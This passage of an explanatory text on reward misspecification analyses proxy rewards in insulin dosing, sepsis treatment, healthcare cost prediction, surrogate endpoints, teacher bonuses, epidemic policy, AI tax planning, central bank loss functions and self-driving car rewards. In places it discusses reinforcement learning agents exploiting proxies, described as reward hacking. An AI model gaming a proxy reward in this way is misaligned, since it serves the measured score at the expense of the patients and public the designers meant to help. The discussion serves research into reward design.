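The glucose simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes whose blood sugar sensor is noisy. Every five minutes, the agent receives the last four hours of readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The doses affect both the patient's health and her bills, and researchers using the same simulator have disagreed about which is the true reward.

### Insulin: health risk against cost

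Pan and colleagues trained agents to minimise an index of glycaemic risk, which they say reflects the likelihood of an acute episode of low blood sugar. They then judged the agents by expected cost, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and at these prices their treatment cost more overall.

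At these prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin (1,350/0.32). If a larger network gives 5 extra units a day, the patient spends $584 more a year, and she saves money only if the extra insulin prevents at least one visit every 2.3 years. The extra insulin might therefore save money for a patient who has frequent emergencies but waste it for one who rarely has them.

The rate also depends on who pays. If her insurance leaves her with $100 of each emergency bill but the full price of her insulin, the break-even point falls to about 310 units, so an agent that minimised her costs would be far less likely to use insulin for prevention. These figures leave out the fear, injuries and risk of death that come with an episode. If she would pay another $2,000 to avoid one, the break-even point rises to more than 10,000 units.

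Cost has a worse defect as a true reward. The $1,350 is the price of a visit for low blood sugar, and insulin lowers blood sugar. If the calculation includes no other medical costs, the cheapest policy is to give no insulin, which costs nothing and prevents nearly all such visits but kills the patient. Cost would therefore be a terrible thing to optimise, but Pan and colleagues used it only to compare agents that they had trained to protect health, and it is informative for that.

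Later researchers did optimise it, after swapping the two roles as described in the previous section. In *Correlated Proxies*, the agent's doses stayed close to those of a clinically tuned controller and were only a little more likely to be low, but the patient's blood glucose went far outside the healthy range. Small reductions add up because each dose changes the patient's glucose level at the time of the next dose.

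The proxy and true rewards can be swapped because misspecification is a relation between two reward functions, so each can serve as a flawed proxy for the other. Liu and colleagues also train on cost and judge by health risk, and they keep the original label for the mismatch, "ontological error". Pan and colleagues list the objective as minimising health risk in their summary table, but they treat cost as the true reward in their text. The simulator can show that protecting this patient's health conflicts with saving her money, but it can't show how much she should be willing to pay.

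Health seems the better default, since hardly anyone wants cheap treatment that doesn't work. But research cited by Pan and colleagues documents that some patients ration insulin they can't afford, and the plan with the lowest simulated risk may be dangerous for someone who will skip a third of the doses. The same patient can care about both health and cost. She might want the lowest risk available for $100 a month, and Skalse and Abate showed that a single reward often can't express this kind of limit. Even a designer who chooses health must still decide how to measure it. Liu and colleagues note that the simulator offers several measures of health, and that combining them is difficult without knowing what clinicians intend.

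### Sepsis: survival alone or with intermediate signs

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In septic shock, intravenous fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure, and over 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluids first and, if those fail, vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The paper reports that a single target now looks inappropriate and that the balance between the two treatments is still disputed, so doctors had no settled objective to give a machine.

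Researchers at Imperial College London nevertheless built a system called the AI Clinician, presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes it as a proof of concept. Every four hours, the system recommends one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors. It learned from hospital records, with a reward of 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and no other rewards. Mortality in the records was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

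Survival is the most important outcome, but it reveals little about which treatment decisions were good. Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, one every four hours, and only one outcome, and a patient may survive despite several bad decisions. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* gives this problem as its reason for adding a penalty at every step.

The same scarcity makes it hard to tell whether a learned policy is good. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that estimates from past records may rest on very few patients. If doctors choose the recommended dose 70% of the time, independently at each step, only about 16 in 10,000 patients will have received it at all 18 steps. Those patients may also have been easier to treat. The AI Clinician's results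 are therefore weak evidence that it would save lives, even though its reward was close to what patients and doctors want.

Many designers add intermediate signs, which is a form of reward shaping. The usual ones are lactate, which indicates how short of oxygen the cells are, and the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4, so that 24 is the worst total. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* and *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* both give a formula of this form:

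r = C₀ × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and tanh maps any change to a value between −1 and 1. With negative coefficients, the reward falls when a patient gets worse. In GYMIC, a sepsis simulator that *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* examines, these terms supplement a large reward for discharge or a large penalty for death.

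Whether such terms distort the policy depends on their size and form. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (2025), which applies a similar design to temperature and blood pressure, subtracts 0.3 for each point SOFA rises and adds 0.3 for each point it falls. The final reward is 50 for survival at 28 days and −50 for death. Without discounting, the changes in SOFA add up to the difference between the first and last scores, so even a fall from 24 to 0 adds only 7.2 to the total reward, while survival and death differ by 100. This design is close to the potential-based shaping described earlier and is very unlikely to lead the agent to accept more deaths in exchange for better SOFA scores.

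The discount factor in that study is 0.99 per two-hour step, so the final reward counts for 43% of its face value after a week (84 steps) and about 8% after three weeks. The paper's claim that this factor makes late deaths count nearly as much as early ones holds only if runs are short.

The lactate term in the formula is less safe, because tanh treats one large change differently from several small ones. If a patient's lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the penalty is almost exactly C₂. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, each fall adds 0.76 C₂, for a total of about 3.05 C₂. Lactate is back where it started, but the term has added about 2 C₂ to the episode's reward. It would have added nothing if lactate had never changed. An agent may never learn to exploit this, because doctors can't raise and lower lactate at will, but the reward is still higher for a crisis followed by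 a slow recovery than for no crisis. Using the plain change in lactate would remove the problem, though extreme readings would have more influence.

SOFA has a different flaw as a reward for this task, because its circulation score depends on the vasopressors themselves. By the standard definition, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor scores 1, while a patient on a low dose of noradrenaline gets a worse score of 3, even if the drug has restored her pressure. Starting the drug can therefore reduce the agent's reward immediately, whether or not it helps the patient. This scoring suits SOFA's original purpose, since a patient who needs the drug is in a worse state than one who doesn't, but it is less suited to deciding whether to give the drug.

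Another approach estimates the patient's prospects at each step. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* uses the log odds of death in hospital as a cost and sums them over the patient's future, so lower totals are better. Because the log odds at each step already predict the patient's outcome, this resembles the confusion of reward with value that Marklund and colleagues analysed. At a 10% risk of death, the log odds are about −2.2. Taken literally, this means a patient who spends 20 steps at that risk scores −44, which is better than the −11 for a patient who goes home after 5 steps at the same risk. At an 80% risk, each step adds about 1.4, so a patient who dies early would have a lower total than one who survives longer at that risk. Designers could correct for this by comparing stays of equal length. The paper says that medical experts can replace its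 cost function, and that there is relatively little clinical literature on what to optimise in sepsis.

Researchers have not agreed on a reward, and their designs vary. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* combines changes in SOFA with survival after 90 days, while GYMIC counts discharge from intensive care as success. Counting discharge as success is a scope error if a patient dies a week later. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* defines seven rewards, one for each possible combination of three sets of criteria for diagnosing sepsis.

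A good reward also can't make up for a bad model of the patient. Some treatments in GYMIC's training data occurred only a few times and always ended well, so the simulator treats them as certain cures. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* calls them "silver bullets" and warns that in reality they are risky and potentially very harmful. If three patients each have an 80% chance of survival, all three will survive about half the time, so some rare treatments are bound to look perfect. An agent that prescribes them is maximising survival, as intended, but only inside the simulator. The proposed remedy is a penalty for high doses, which the paper calls a necessary instance of confirmation bias. The penalty adds a belief about good treatment to the reward, when the agent was supposed to test that belief.

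### Healthcare spending as a measure of need

A proxy can do harm even in a system that doesn't learn by trial and error. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to decide whom to consider for the limited places. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Health systems treated a high prediction as a sign of high need.

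Using cost as a proxy for need is reasonable, because sick people need care, care costs money, and insurers record every payment. The scores also predicted cost well, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, which only the top 3% of scores passed, they had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients, a gap that Obermeyer and colleagues link to poorer access to care and unequal treatment within the health system.

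Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions. One can take time off for appointments and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't and costs $6,000. A program that ranks people by predicted cost puts the first patient higher, and more accurate predictions would make it do so more reliably. More data would not fix this, because the error is in the label (the quantity the program learns to predict).

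Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained new predictors with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

The new label is better, but it is still a proxy. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. The sickest patients also may not be the ones to put first, because a programme with few places might do more good for people whose illness it can still change. Measuring that benefit would require estimating how each patient would fare with and without the extra help.

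*Correlated Proxies* lists this case among the real-world harms of reward hacking. It is better described as misspecification, since the study compared labels and did not find that patients fared worse as the program got better at predicting cost. The case only partly supports the idea that conflicting goals cause misspecification. Health systems want both to help sick patients and to save money, and designers may have chosen cost because it seemed to serve both goals. But a designer who cared only about need could have made the same mistake, because health systems had records of cost but not of need.

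### A surrogate that improved while patients died

Medical researchers knew about this problem long before they used machine learning. They use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced frequent extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many doctors prescribed them expecting them to also prevent deaths.

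The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient. They then took the patients whose extra beats had been suppressed and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or take a placebo. Judging by the surrogate, the treatment had therefore worked for everyone in the comparison. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

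An invented example shows how a surrogate can predict death well and still mislead. Suppose that 8% of untreated patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 3% of those without them. A drug suppresses the extra beats in 80% of patients who have them, so a doctor might expect it to cut deaths from 8% to 4% (0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 3%). But if the drug also triggers fatal rhythms that add 5 percentage points to every treated patient's risk, 9% of treated patients die. The surrogate still predicts death among them, because 8% of those whose extra beats were suppressed die, compared with 13% of the others. The positive correlations in Pan and colleagues' simulators were misleading in the same way.

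CAST involved no learning algorithm, but drug developers and doctors had been selecting treatments for their effect on a surrogate, the suppression of extra heartbeats, which is a slow kind of optimisation. The surrogate left out the drugs' own danger, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats while making patients less safe.

### When surrogates are worth using

Refusing to use surrogates would also lead to deaths. To detect a fall in deaths from 4% to 3% by the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group and must run long enough for the deaths to occur. A trial that measures blood pressure instead needs about 140 patients in each group to detect a fall of 5 mmHg, if the standard deviation between patients is 15 mmHg, and may have results within weeks. For a new and deadly disease, the slower trial may finish too late to help most of the people who already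 have it. During the HIV epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration created a faster route called accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious condition if a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Companies then have to run further trials to confirm the benefit.

Statisticians have developed tests for whether a surrogate can be relied on in this way. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a surrogate should capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate value, risk should then be the same whichever treatment they received. The extra beats in the invented example fail this test, because patients without them have a 3% risk if untreated and an 8% risk if on the drug. The condition is demanding, and checking it requires the final outcome data that the surrogate was supposed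 to replace.

A more practical method is to compare whole trials. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) distinguish whether a surrogate predicts outcomes for individual patients from whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. To test the latter, researchers collect many randomised trials and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. In reinforcement learning, this corresponds to comparing the proxy and the true reward across policies instead of across runs of one policy.

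This kind of validation covers only treatments similar to those in the trials. A surrogate that works for ten drugs may fail for an eleventh that acts on the body differently. A learning agent makes this problem worse because it searches a huge number of treatment policies for those that score best on the surrogate, and some may raise the score in a way that no trial has examined. A hospital that used SOFA to train a dosing system could reduce this risk by penalising the agent for straying from ordinary treatment, as *Correlated Proxies* did in its simulators. The hospital would still need to count deaths in a trial before relying on the system, and probably again after retraining it.

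## Economics and public policy: growth, equality and health

Employers face much the same problem as doctors who rely on surrogate endpoints. A school can count its pupils' correct answers on a standardised test, but it has no comparable measure of their curiosity. When it pays teachers a bonus for test results, it is in effect writing a reward function for them, and economists have studied the consequences for decades.

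### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of a teacher's bonus to help explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. In the paper's model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. The teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test covers, and skills such as creative thinking, which it doesn't. The school pays her a salary plus a bonus proportional to the test results, and she weighs the bonus against the strain of extra work. The model assumes that she would teach some of both without a bonus, because people enjoy work up to a point.

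A bonus leads a teacher to spend more time on the tested skills. The extra work makes every hour spent on anything else more of a strain, so she spends less time on the untested skills.

Suppose that without a bonus she spends 20 hours a week on each. Every euro of bonus per tested hour adds 4 tested hours and removes 2 untested ones, and a bonus of b euros causes her extra strain worth 2b² euros. A tested hour is worth €5 to the school, and an untested hour is worth v euros. The bonus itself only moves money from the school to the teacher, so their combined gain is

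5 × 4b − v × 2b − 2b²

A school that ignored the untested skills would set b at 5, paying the teacher the full value of each hour spent on tested skills. The last column of the table shows the weekly result.

| Value of an untested hour | Best bonus per tested hour | Tested and untested hours at the best bonus | Combined gain from a €5 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €5 | 40 and 10 | €50 |
| €5 | €2.50 | 30 and 15 | €0 |
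| €10 | €0 | 20 and 20 | −€50 |

In the last row a fixed salary is best, even though the school measures tested hours perfectly and the teacher responds strongly to money. The best bonus in this example equals the value of a tested hour minus the value of the half hour of untested time it displaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula, which also lowers the bonus if test scores depend heavily on luck and the teacher dislikes risk. If untested hours are valuable enough, the formula gives a negative bonus, in effect a fine for good results. A teacher could avoid it by letting the scores slip, so the school would do better to pay no bonus at all.

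The model helps to explain how conflict and poor measurement combine, which the argument of Pan and colleagues leaves open. If the school could measure both kinds of skill, it could pay for both. If the two didn't compete for the teacher's effort, a bonus for one would not harm the other. Where teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the formula even recommends a larger bonus than the tested skill would justify on its own. The damage in the table needs both an unmeasured goal and a conflict. (A bonus can also tempt people to falsify the measurement. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.)

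A second case in the paper is more extreme. A homeowner wants a contractor to work carefully and finish on time, but can measure only the completion date. The contractor finds both kinds of effort equally tiring, and careless work is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all of the contractor's effort away from care, so a fixed price is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This sudden shift in effort resembles the jump on the straight Pareto front described earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why contracts for home improvements seldom reward punctuality, while those for commercial buildings often do, since commercial buyers can specify and check quality. They mention another possible reason, that homeowners keep changing the plans.

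### What carries over to machines

Weak incentives work in these examples because the worker already wants to do some of the unmeasured task. A reinforcement learning agent has no such motivation. Halving every reward doesn't weaken its incentives, because the ranking of policies stays the same. If the reward is always zero, the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

The lesson still applies to the relative size of rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that when some important goals are hard to reward, designers may need to reward an easily measured goal less than seems right, or leave it out. The delivery robot's designers know that the bumper switch misses most frightened pedestrians, so they could lower the weight on speed.

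A weak bonus also has a closer equivalent in machine learning. Some of the experiments described earlier penalised agents for straying from a base policy, such as a model of human driving. The base policy is like the teacher's own motivation, since it includes careful behaviour that the reward leaves out. Halving the proxy reward while keeping the penalty the same makes the agent depart less from that behaviour. This only helps if the base policy is reasonably good, just as a fixed salary works badly for a teacher who does nothing without a bonus.

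Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing tasks between workers by how easy the tasks are to measure, so that one worker takes the measurable tasks and gets strong incentives while another takes the rest. A school could hire separate teachers for arithmetic drills and essay writing. But a robot's speed and care are features of the same journey, so no one can assign them to different machines.

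### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A bonus scheme is part of a contract, and economists have long accepted that contracts leave things out. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a reward function is supposed to do the same. Their example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties presumably didn't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

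Several of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to reward functions. People can't foresee everything, and spelling out every case takes more effort than it is worth. A court can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't verify, just as a designer can't use a reward that no known algorithm can learn from. The parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap deliberately because they plan to revise the agreement once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

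*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models. It describes two obstacles to writing a complete reward function: the real world contains too many situations to list, and human values are hard to translate into rewards even for the situations we can list.

Most of these reasons have little to do with conflicting goals. The buyer and seller of the peas didn't mention hurricanes because they didn't think of them. Contract theory therefore supports the claim that misspecification is normal, but attributes it more to limited foresight than Pan and colleagues do.

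Employment contracts and reward functions differ in what happens when they leave something out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path after training, the robot knocks it over because the reward has no penalty for doing so. A human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, that other employers might hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed. Courts and social norms have in effect added a term to her contract. Her employer relies on this when he signs a short contract. She relies on it too, because the same norms protect her from unreasonable demands, such as having to finish the job when he has locked her out.

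The robot has no such terms. A rule against breaking things would not supply them, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and treat those actions as worse. Language models can probably do much of the predicting already, because people write about norms so often. The machine must still be built to act on those predictions, because one that can predict that people would condemn breaking the vase may break it anyway if its training rewarded only moving the boxes.

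Their other suggestion, from the economics of ownership, is that when a contract can't cover everything, it may be best to sell the business to the person doing the work, who then bears all the consequences. Fast-food chains offer some evidence that ownership changes which incentives make sense. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of chains such as McDonald's kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no incentive pay. Strong sales incentives are safer for a franchisee because she damages her own asset if she neglects the building or annoys the customers.

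The equivalent for a machine would be a reward based on the results of the whole enterprise. A program that tags photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. Offensive tags would probably lower its reward on all three counts. But these quantities are proxies too, and an owner's interests can diverge from the public's. A program rewarded for revenue could still increase its reward by keeping people watching longer than is good for them.

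### An epidemic and its political cost

Governments have to balance the interests of people who have no contract with one another. In one of the simulators that Pan and colleagues used, a reinforcement learning agent sets social distancing rules at one of five levels during a COVID-19 epidemic. The simulated population is based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day, the agent sees test results, which may miss many infections, and chooses to raise, lower or keep the current level.

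The true reward covers public health, the economy and political cost, while the proxy omits political cost. Liu and colleagues list the weights for the version of the simulator they used in their work on robust optimisation.

| Term | Weight in the proxy | Weight in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 10 | 10 |
| Lower level of restrictions | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Smooth changes of level | 0.01 | 0.01 |
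| Political cost | none | 10 |

The proxy drops one of the two terms with the largest weights in the table. The terms have different units, so these weights do not mean that infections matter 100 times as much as restrictions.

Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones. They kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so they did well on health and the economy. Pan and colleagues still count this as a failure because restrictions imposed when the public could see few signs of infection might provoke unrest.

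A simple calculation shows why acting early can be effective. Suppose weekly cases start at 100, double after each week without restrictions and halve after each week with them. One government waits until cases reach 1,600 and then needs four weeks of restrictions to bring them back to 100. Another imposes restrictions whenever cases reach 200 and lifts them a week later. Over eight weeks, both governments restrict people for four weeks, but the first has 4,500 cases and the second has 1,200. But the second government has to explain four separate weeks of restrictions, each when hardly anyone is ill.

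If the only goals were to protect health and limit the total burden of restrictions, the early policy would be better for everyone. Whether it is a failure depends on what political cost represents, which could be any of at least three things.

It might mean the government's popularity, which officials may care about a great deal. But citizens have little reason to want more infections just to make their leaders look better. In that case, an agent that ignored popularity would serve the public better than one that protected the government's popularity.

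It might also mean the harm that unrest does, or the wrong of restricting people's freedom without giving them good reasons. Avoiding these is a real goal, and the designers make an error if they leave it out. People disagree about how much infection they would accept to avoid either one.

Finally, political cost might reflect the risk that people will stop obeying rules they consider pointless. In that case, early restrictions would work less well than the simulator predicts, and infections would rise. The designers should then correct the simulator's model of how people behave rather than penalise early restrictions in the reward, which would hide the mistake.

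The experiment doesn't show which of these readings is right, because it did not measure unrest or model any disobedience resulting from it. If the political weight were zero, the proxy would be the true reward and the larger agents would just be better at the task. Above some weight, the early policy becomes a failure rather than an improvement, and the researchers chose a weight above that threshold. The behaviour is reward hacking by definition, but it is much weaker evidence of harm than the cars that never left the slip road. It is still a good example of conflicting goals, since the agent did well on two of them by neglecting the third.

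Liu and colleagues also tested a version of their robust method that guards only against wrong weights on the goals the proxy includes. This version lost some of its advantage when they judged it on features missing from training, such as political cost, so guarding against wrong weights gives limited protection when the proxy leaves out a goal.

### Taxes that balance equality and productivity

Pan and colleagues compare the epidemic simulator to the AI Economist, a system that learns tax policy by making the trade-off between two goals explicit and then optimising it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe a small simulated world in which people gather materials, trade them and build houses. More skilled people earn more for the same work. A planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to everyone in equal shares.

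Both the planner and the people are reinforcement learning agents. Each person maximises a utility that rises with money, at a diminishing rate, and falls with labour. The planner maximises social welfare. Every change in taxes alters what people gain from working, so they change their behaviour, and the planner has to adapt in turn. To keep learning stable, the researchers introduced labour costs and taxes gradually and exposed the people to random tax rates before the planner began to learn.

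"The AI Economist" uses two definitions of social welfare. One multiplies equality by productivity. The other averages everyone's utility, giving more weight to people with lower pre-tax incomes.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method in an economy where everyone makes a single decision about how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates in such an economy, and the system learned nearly the same rates. In one version of the larger world, with four people, the system's tax rates produced 8% higher average utility than Saez's formula and 12% higher equality times productivity, even though the simulated people learned ways to reduce their tax bills.

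An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports that the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. The product of the two rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). On average, the learned taxes had a higher top rate than either Saez's formula or a simplified US federal income tax.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much equality matters. Multiplying the two treats a 1% gain in either as equally good. Someone who cares less about equality could raise it to a power below 1 before multiplying. On these figures, they would still prefer the learned taxes to no taxes if the power were above about 0.3. The choice between these taxes and no taxes therefore doesn't depend much on the weight given to equality, though the best tax rates may.

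A hypothetical economy with two people shows how the welfare function can change the answer. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, scaled so that equality runs from 0 (one person has everything) to 1 (both have the same).

| Tax | Richer person's income | Poorer person's income | Total | Equality | Equality × total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
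| None | 91 | 9 | 100 | 0.18 | 18 | 12.5 |
| Moderate | 64 | 25 | 89 | 0.56 | 50 | 13.0 |
| High | 36 | 30 | 66 | 0.91 | 60 | 11.5 |

A planner that maximises total income chooses no tax, while one that maximises equality times income chooses the high tax. A third planner chooses the moderate tax because it maximises the sum of the square roots of the incomes (last column), a simple way to represent the diminishing value of money. The planners would choose different taxes even if all three optimised perfectly and agreed on every fact about the economy.

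The product also gives no weight to a gain for the richest person, a judgement that its designers may not have noticed. With two people, it always equals twice the poorer person's income, so the richer person's income has no effect. With four people, an extra coin adds 0 to the product if it goes to the richest, ⅔ if it goes to the second richest, 1⅓ if it goes to the third and 2 if it goes to the poorest, as long as their order stays the same. Many people who like the idea of "equality times productivity" would hesitate to say that a gain for the richest person is worth nothing.

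The product of equality and productivity also ignores effort. Suppose a new tax schedule makes everyone work twice as long for 10% more income. Equality stays the same and productivity rises by 10%, so the product does too, although everyone may be worse off. The utility-based definition treats the extra labour as a loss. In Pan and colleagues' terms, designers who chose the product as a convenient summary would have made an ontological error.

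These results offer little guidance on what a real government should do. Zheng and colleagues warn that their conclusions are not meant for real economies, because the simulation leaves out much of what people do and how they differ. A planner also has an advantage when researchers judge it by the objective it was trained on. The system is more useful for showing officials which taxes follow from which goals, so that they can debate the goals knowing the consequences.

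### A central bank's weight

Monetary policy is a field where such arguments already take place in public. Economists often describe a central bank as minimising a loss function:

L = (inflation gap)² + λ × (output gap)²

The inflation gap is the difference between inflation and the bank's target, and the output gap is the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than it can sustain. The weight λ (lambda) sets the importance of the output gap relative to the inflation gap. A loss is a reward with its sign reversed, so this formula combines two goals into a single reward, which is called scalarisation.

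Suppose an energy shortage has pushed inflation to 4% when the target is 2%. By raising interest rates, the bank can lower inflation by half a percentage point for every 1% fall in output. If output falls by x%, the loss is (2 − 0.5x)² + λx², which is smallest when x = 2/(0.5 + 2λ).

| λ | Output below its sustainable level | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Neither bank has made a mistake, but the second bank's choice has a loss 36% higher than necessary by the first bank's standards (2.72 against 2), and the first bank's choice has a loss 56% higher by the second bank's standards (5 against 3.2).

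The weight λ matters here because the shortage makes the goals conflict. If consumers instead suddenly spend less, inflation and output may both fall too low, and cutting interest rates raises both. For example, the inflation gap might be −1 point and the output gap −2%. At the same ratio as before, raising output by 2% also raises inflation by 1 point. This closes both gaps, so it is the best policy for any positive λ.

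Laws give some guidance on the weight. The US Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, while the European Union's treaties make price stability the European Central Bank's primary objective. Central banks rarely publish a value of λ, but officials sometimes reveal the weights used in an analysis. In 2012 Janet Yellen, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, presented an interest rate path calculated by putting equal weights on the squared deviations of inflation and unemployment from their desired levels and penalizing abrupt changes in the rate.

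The meaning of "equal weights" depends on the units. By a common rule of thumb, an extra percentage point of unemployment goes with about 2% less output, so a weight of 1 on the squared unemployment gap is equivalent to a λ of 0.25 on the squared output gap. The two rows of the table could therefore both belong to banks that claim to treat their goals equally, one measuring unemployment and the other output.

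Even when the weight is public, other parts of the formula are open to dispute. Squaring the gaps makes large misses count much more than small ones, which seems sensible, but it also treats producing 2% too much as equally bad as producing 2% too little, and many workers would disagree with that. Nobody can observe the output gap directly, so economists estimate how much the economy could sustainably produce, and they often revise their estimates years later. If the first bank overestimated sustainable output by 2%, it would believe that output was 2% too low when it was exactly right, and inflation would stay at 4% instead of falling to 3%.

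The weight that serves people best may also differ from their own. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the society does. If firms and workers expect the bank to tolerate inflation, they set higher prices and wages in advance, and the country gets more inflation without any lasting gain in output. A banker with a lower λ changes those expectations. A deliberately misspecified objective can therefore produce better results than the true one, as in the language model simulation where a wrong reward sped up training. However, a banker with too low a λ would respond too little when a shock threatens jobs.

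Central bankers also treat the formula as a guide. When a bank run or a pandemic raises a problem that the two gaps don't capture, a committee can depart from the formula at its next meeting and explain why to the legislature. An agent trained on the same loss function would keep minimising the two squared gaps until someone retrained it or switched it off.

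## Robots and self-driving cars: progress, safety and comfort

A self-driving car may have to balance its passenger's time against a cyclist's safety within a second, whereas a central bank's committee has weeks to consider a difficult trade-off. The car uses weights that someone chose long before the trip.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving to examine how researchers choose these weights. They argue that a complete reward would cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and external effects such as pollution. It would also have to respect the interests of passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators, whose relative importance may differ between regions and companies.

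Even one of these attributes can be hard to define. An obvious measure of progress is the share of the route that the car has completed. By that measure, a taxi service that drops every passenger off halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels. Comfort is also hard to define. A passenger may be frightened when a driver brakes late, because for a moment she can't tell whether he has seen the danger.

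Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that designers can add them without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a manoeuvre that adds a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60, which a designer can compare with the value of the time it saves. People would still have to agree on the prices, and what they will pay for safety depends partly on how rich they are.

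### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, most of which require no training. Failing any of the first four in the table reveals a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the others is only a warning. They call ten of the 19 papers focus papers, and for these they tried to establish every detail of the reward, usually by writing to the researchers.

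| Check | What it looks for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Pairs of trips that the reward ranks against human consensus | 7 of 9 rewards prefer a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A higher risk of collision than people would accept | All 9 accept more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
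| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that recurs because it pays | A racing car stays in the centre of the track when another line is faster |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward ignores | Without a comfort term, a car may accelerate and brake violently |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice | A collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward that make an agent perform better | All 8 research teams that described their process had done this |
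| Incomplete description | Details missing from the publication | Only 1 of 10 focus papers described its task thoroughly |

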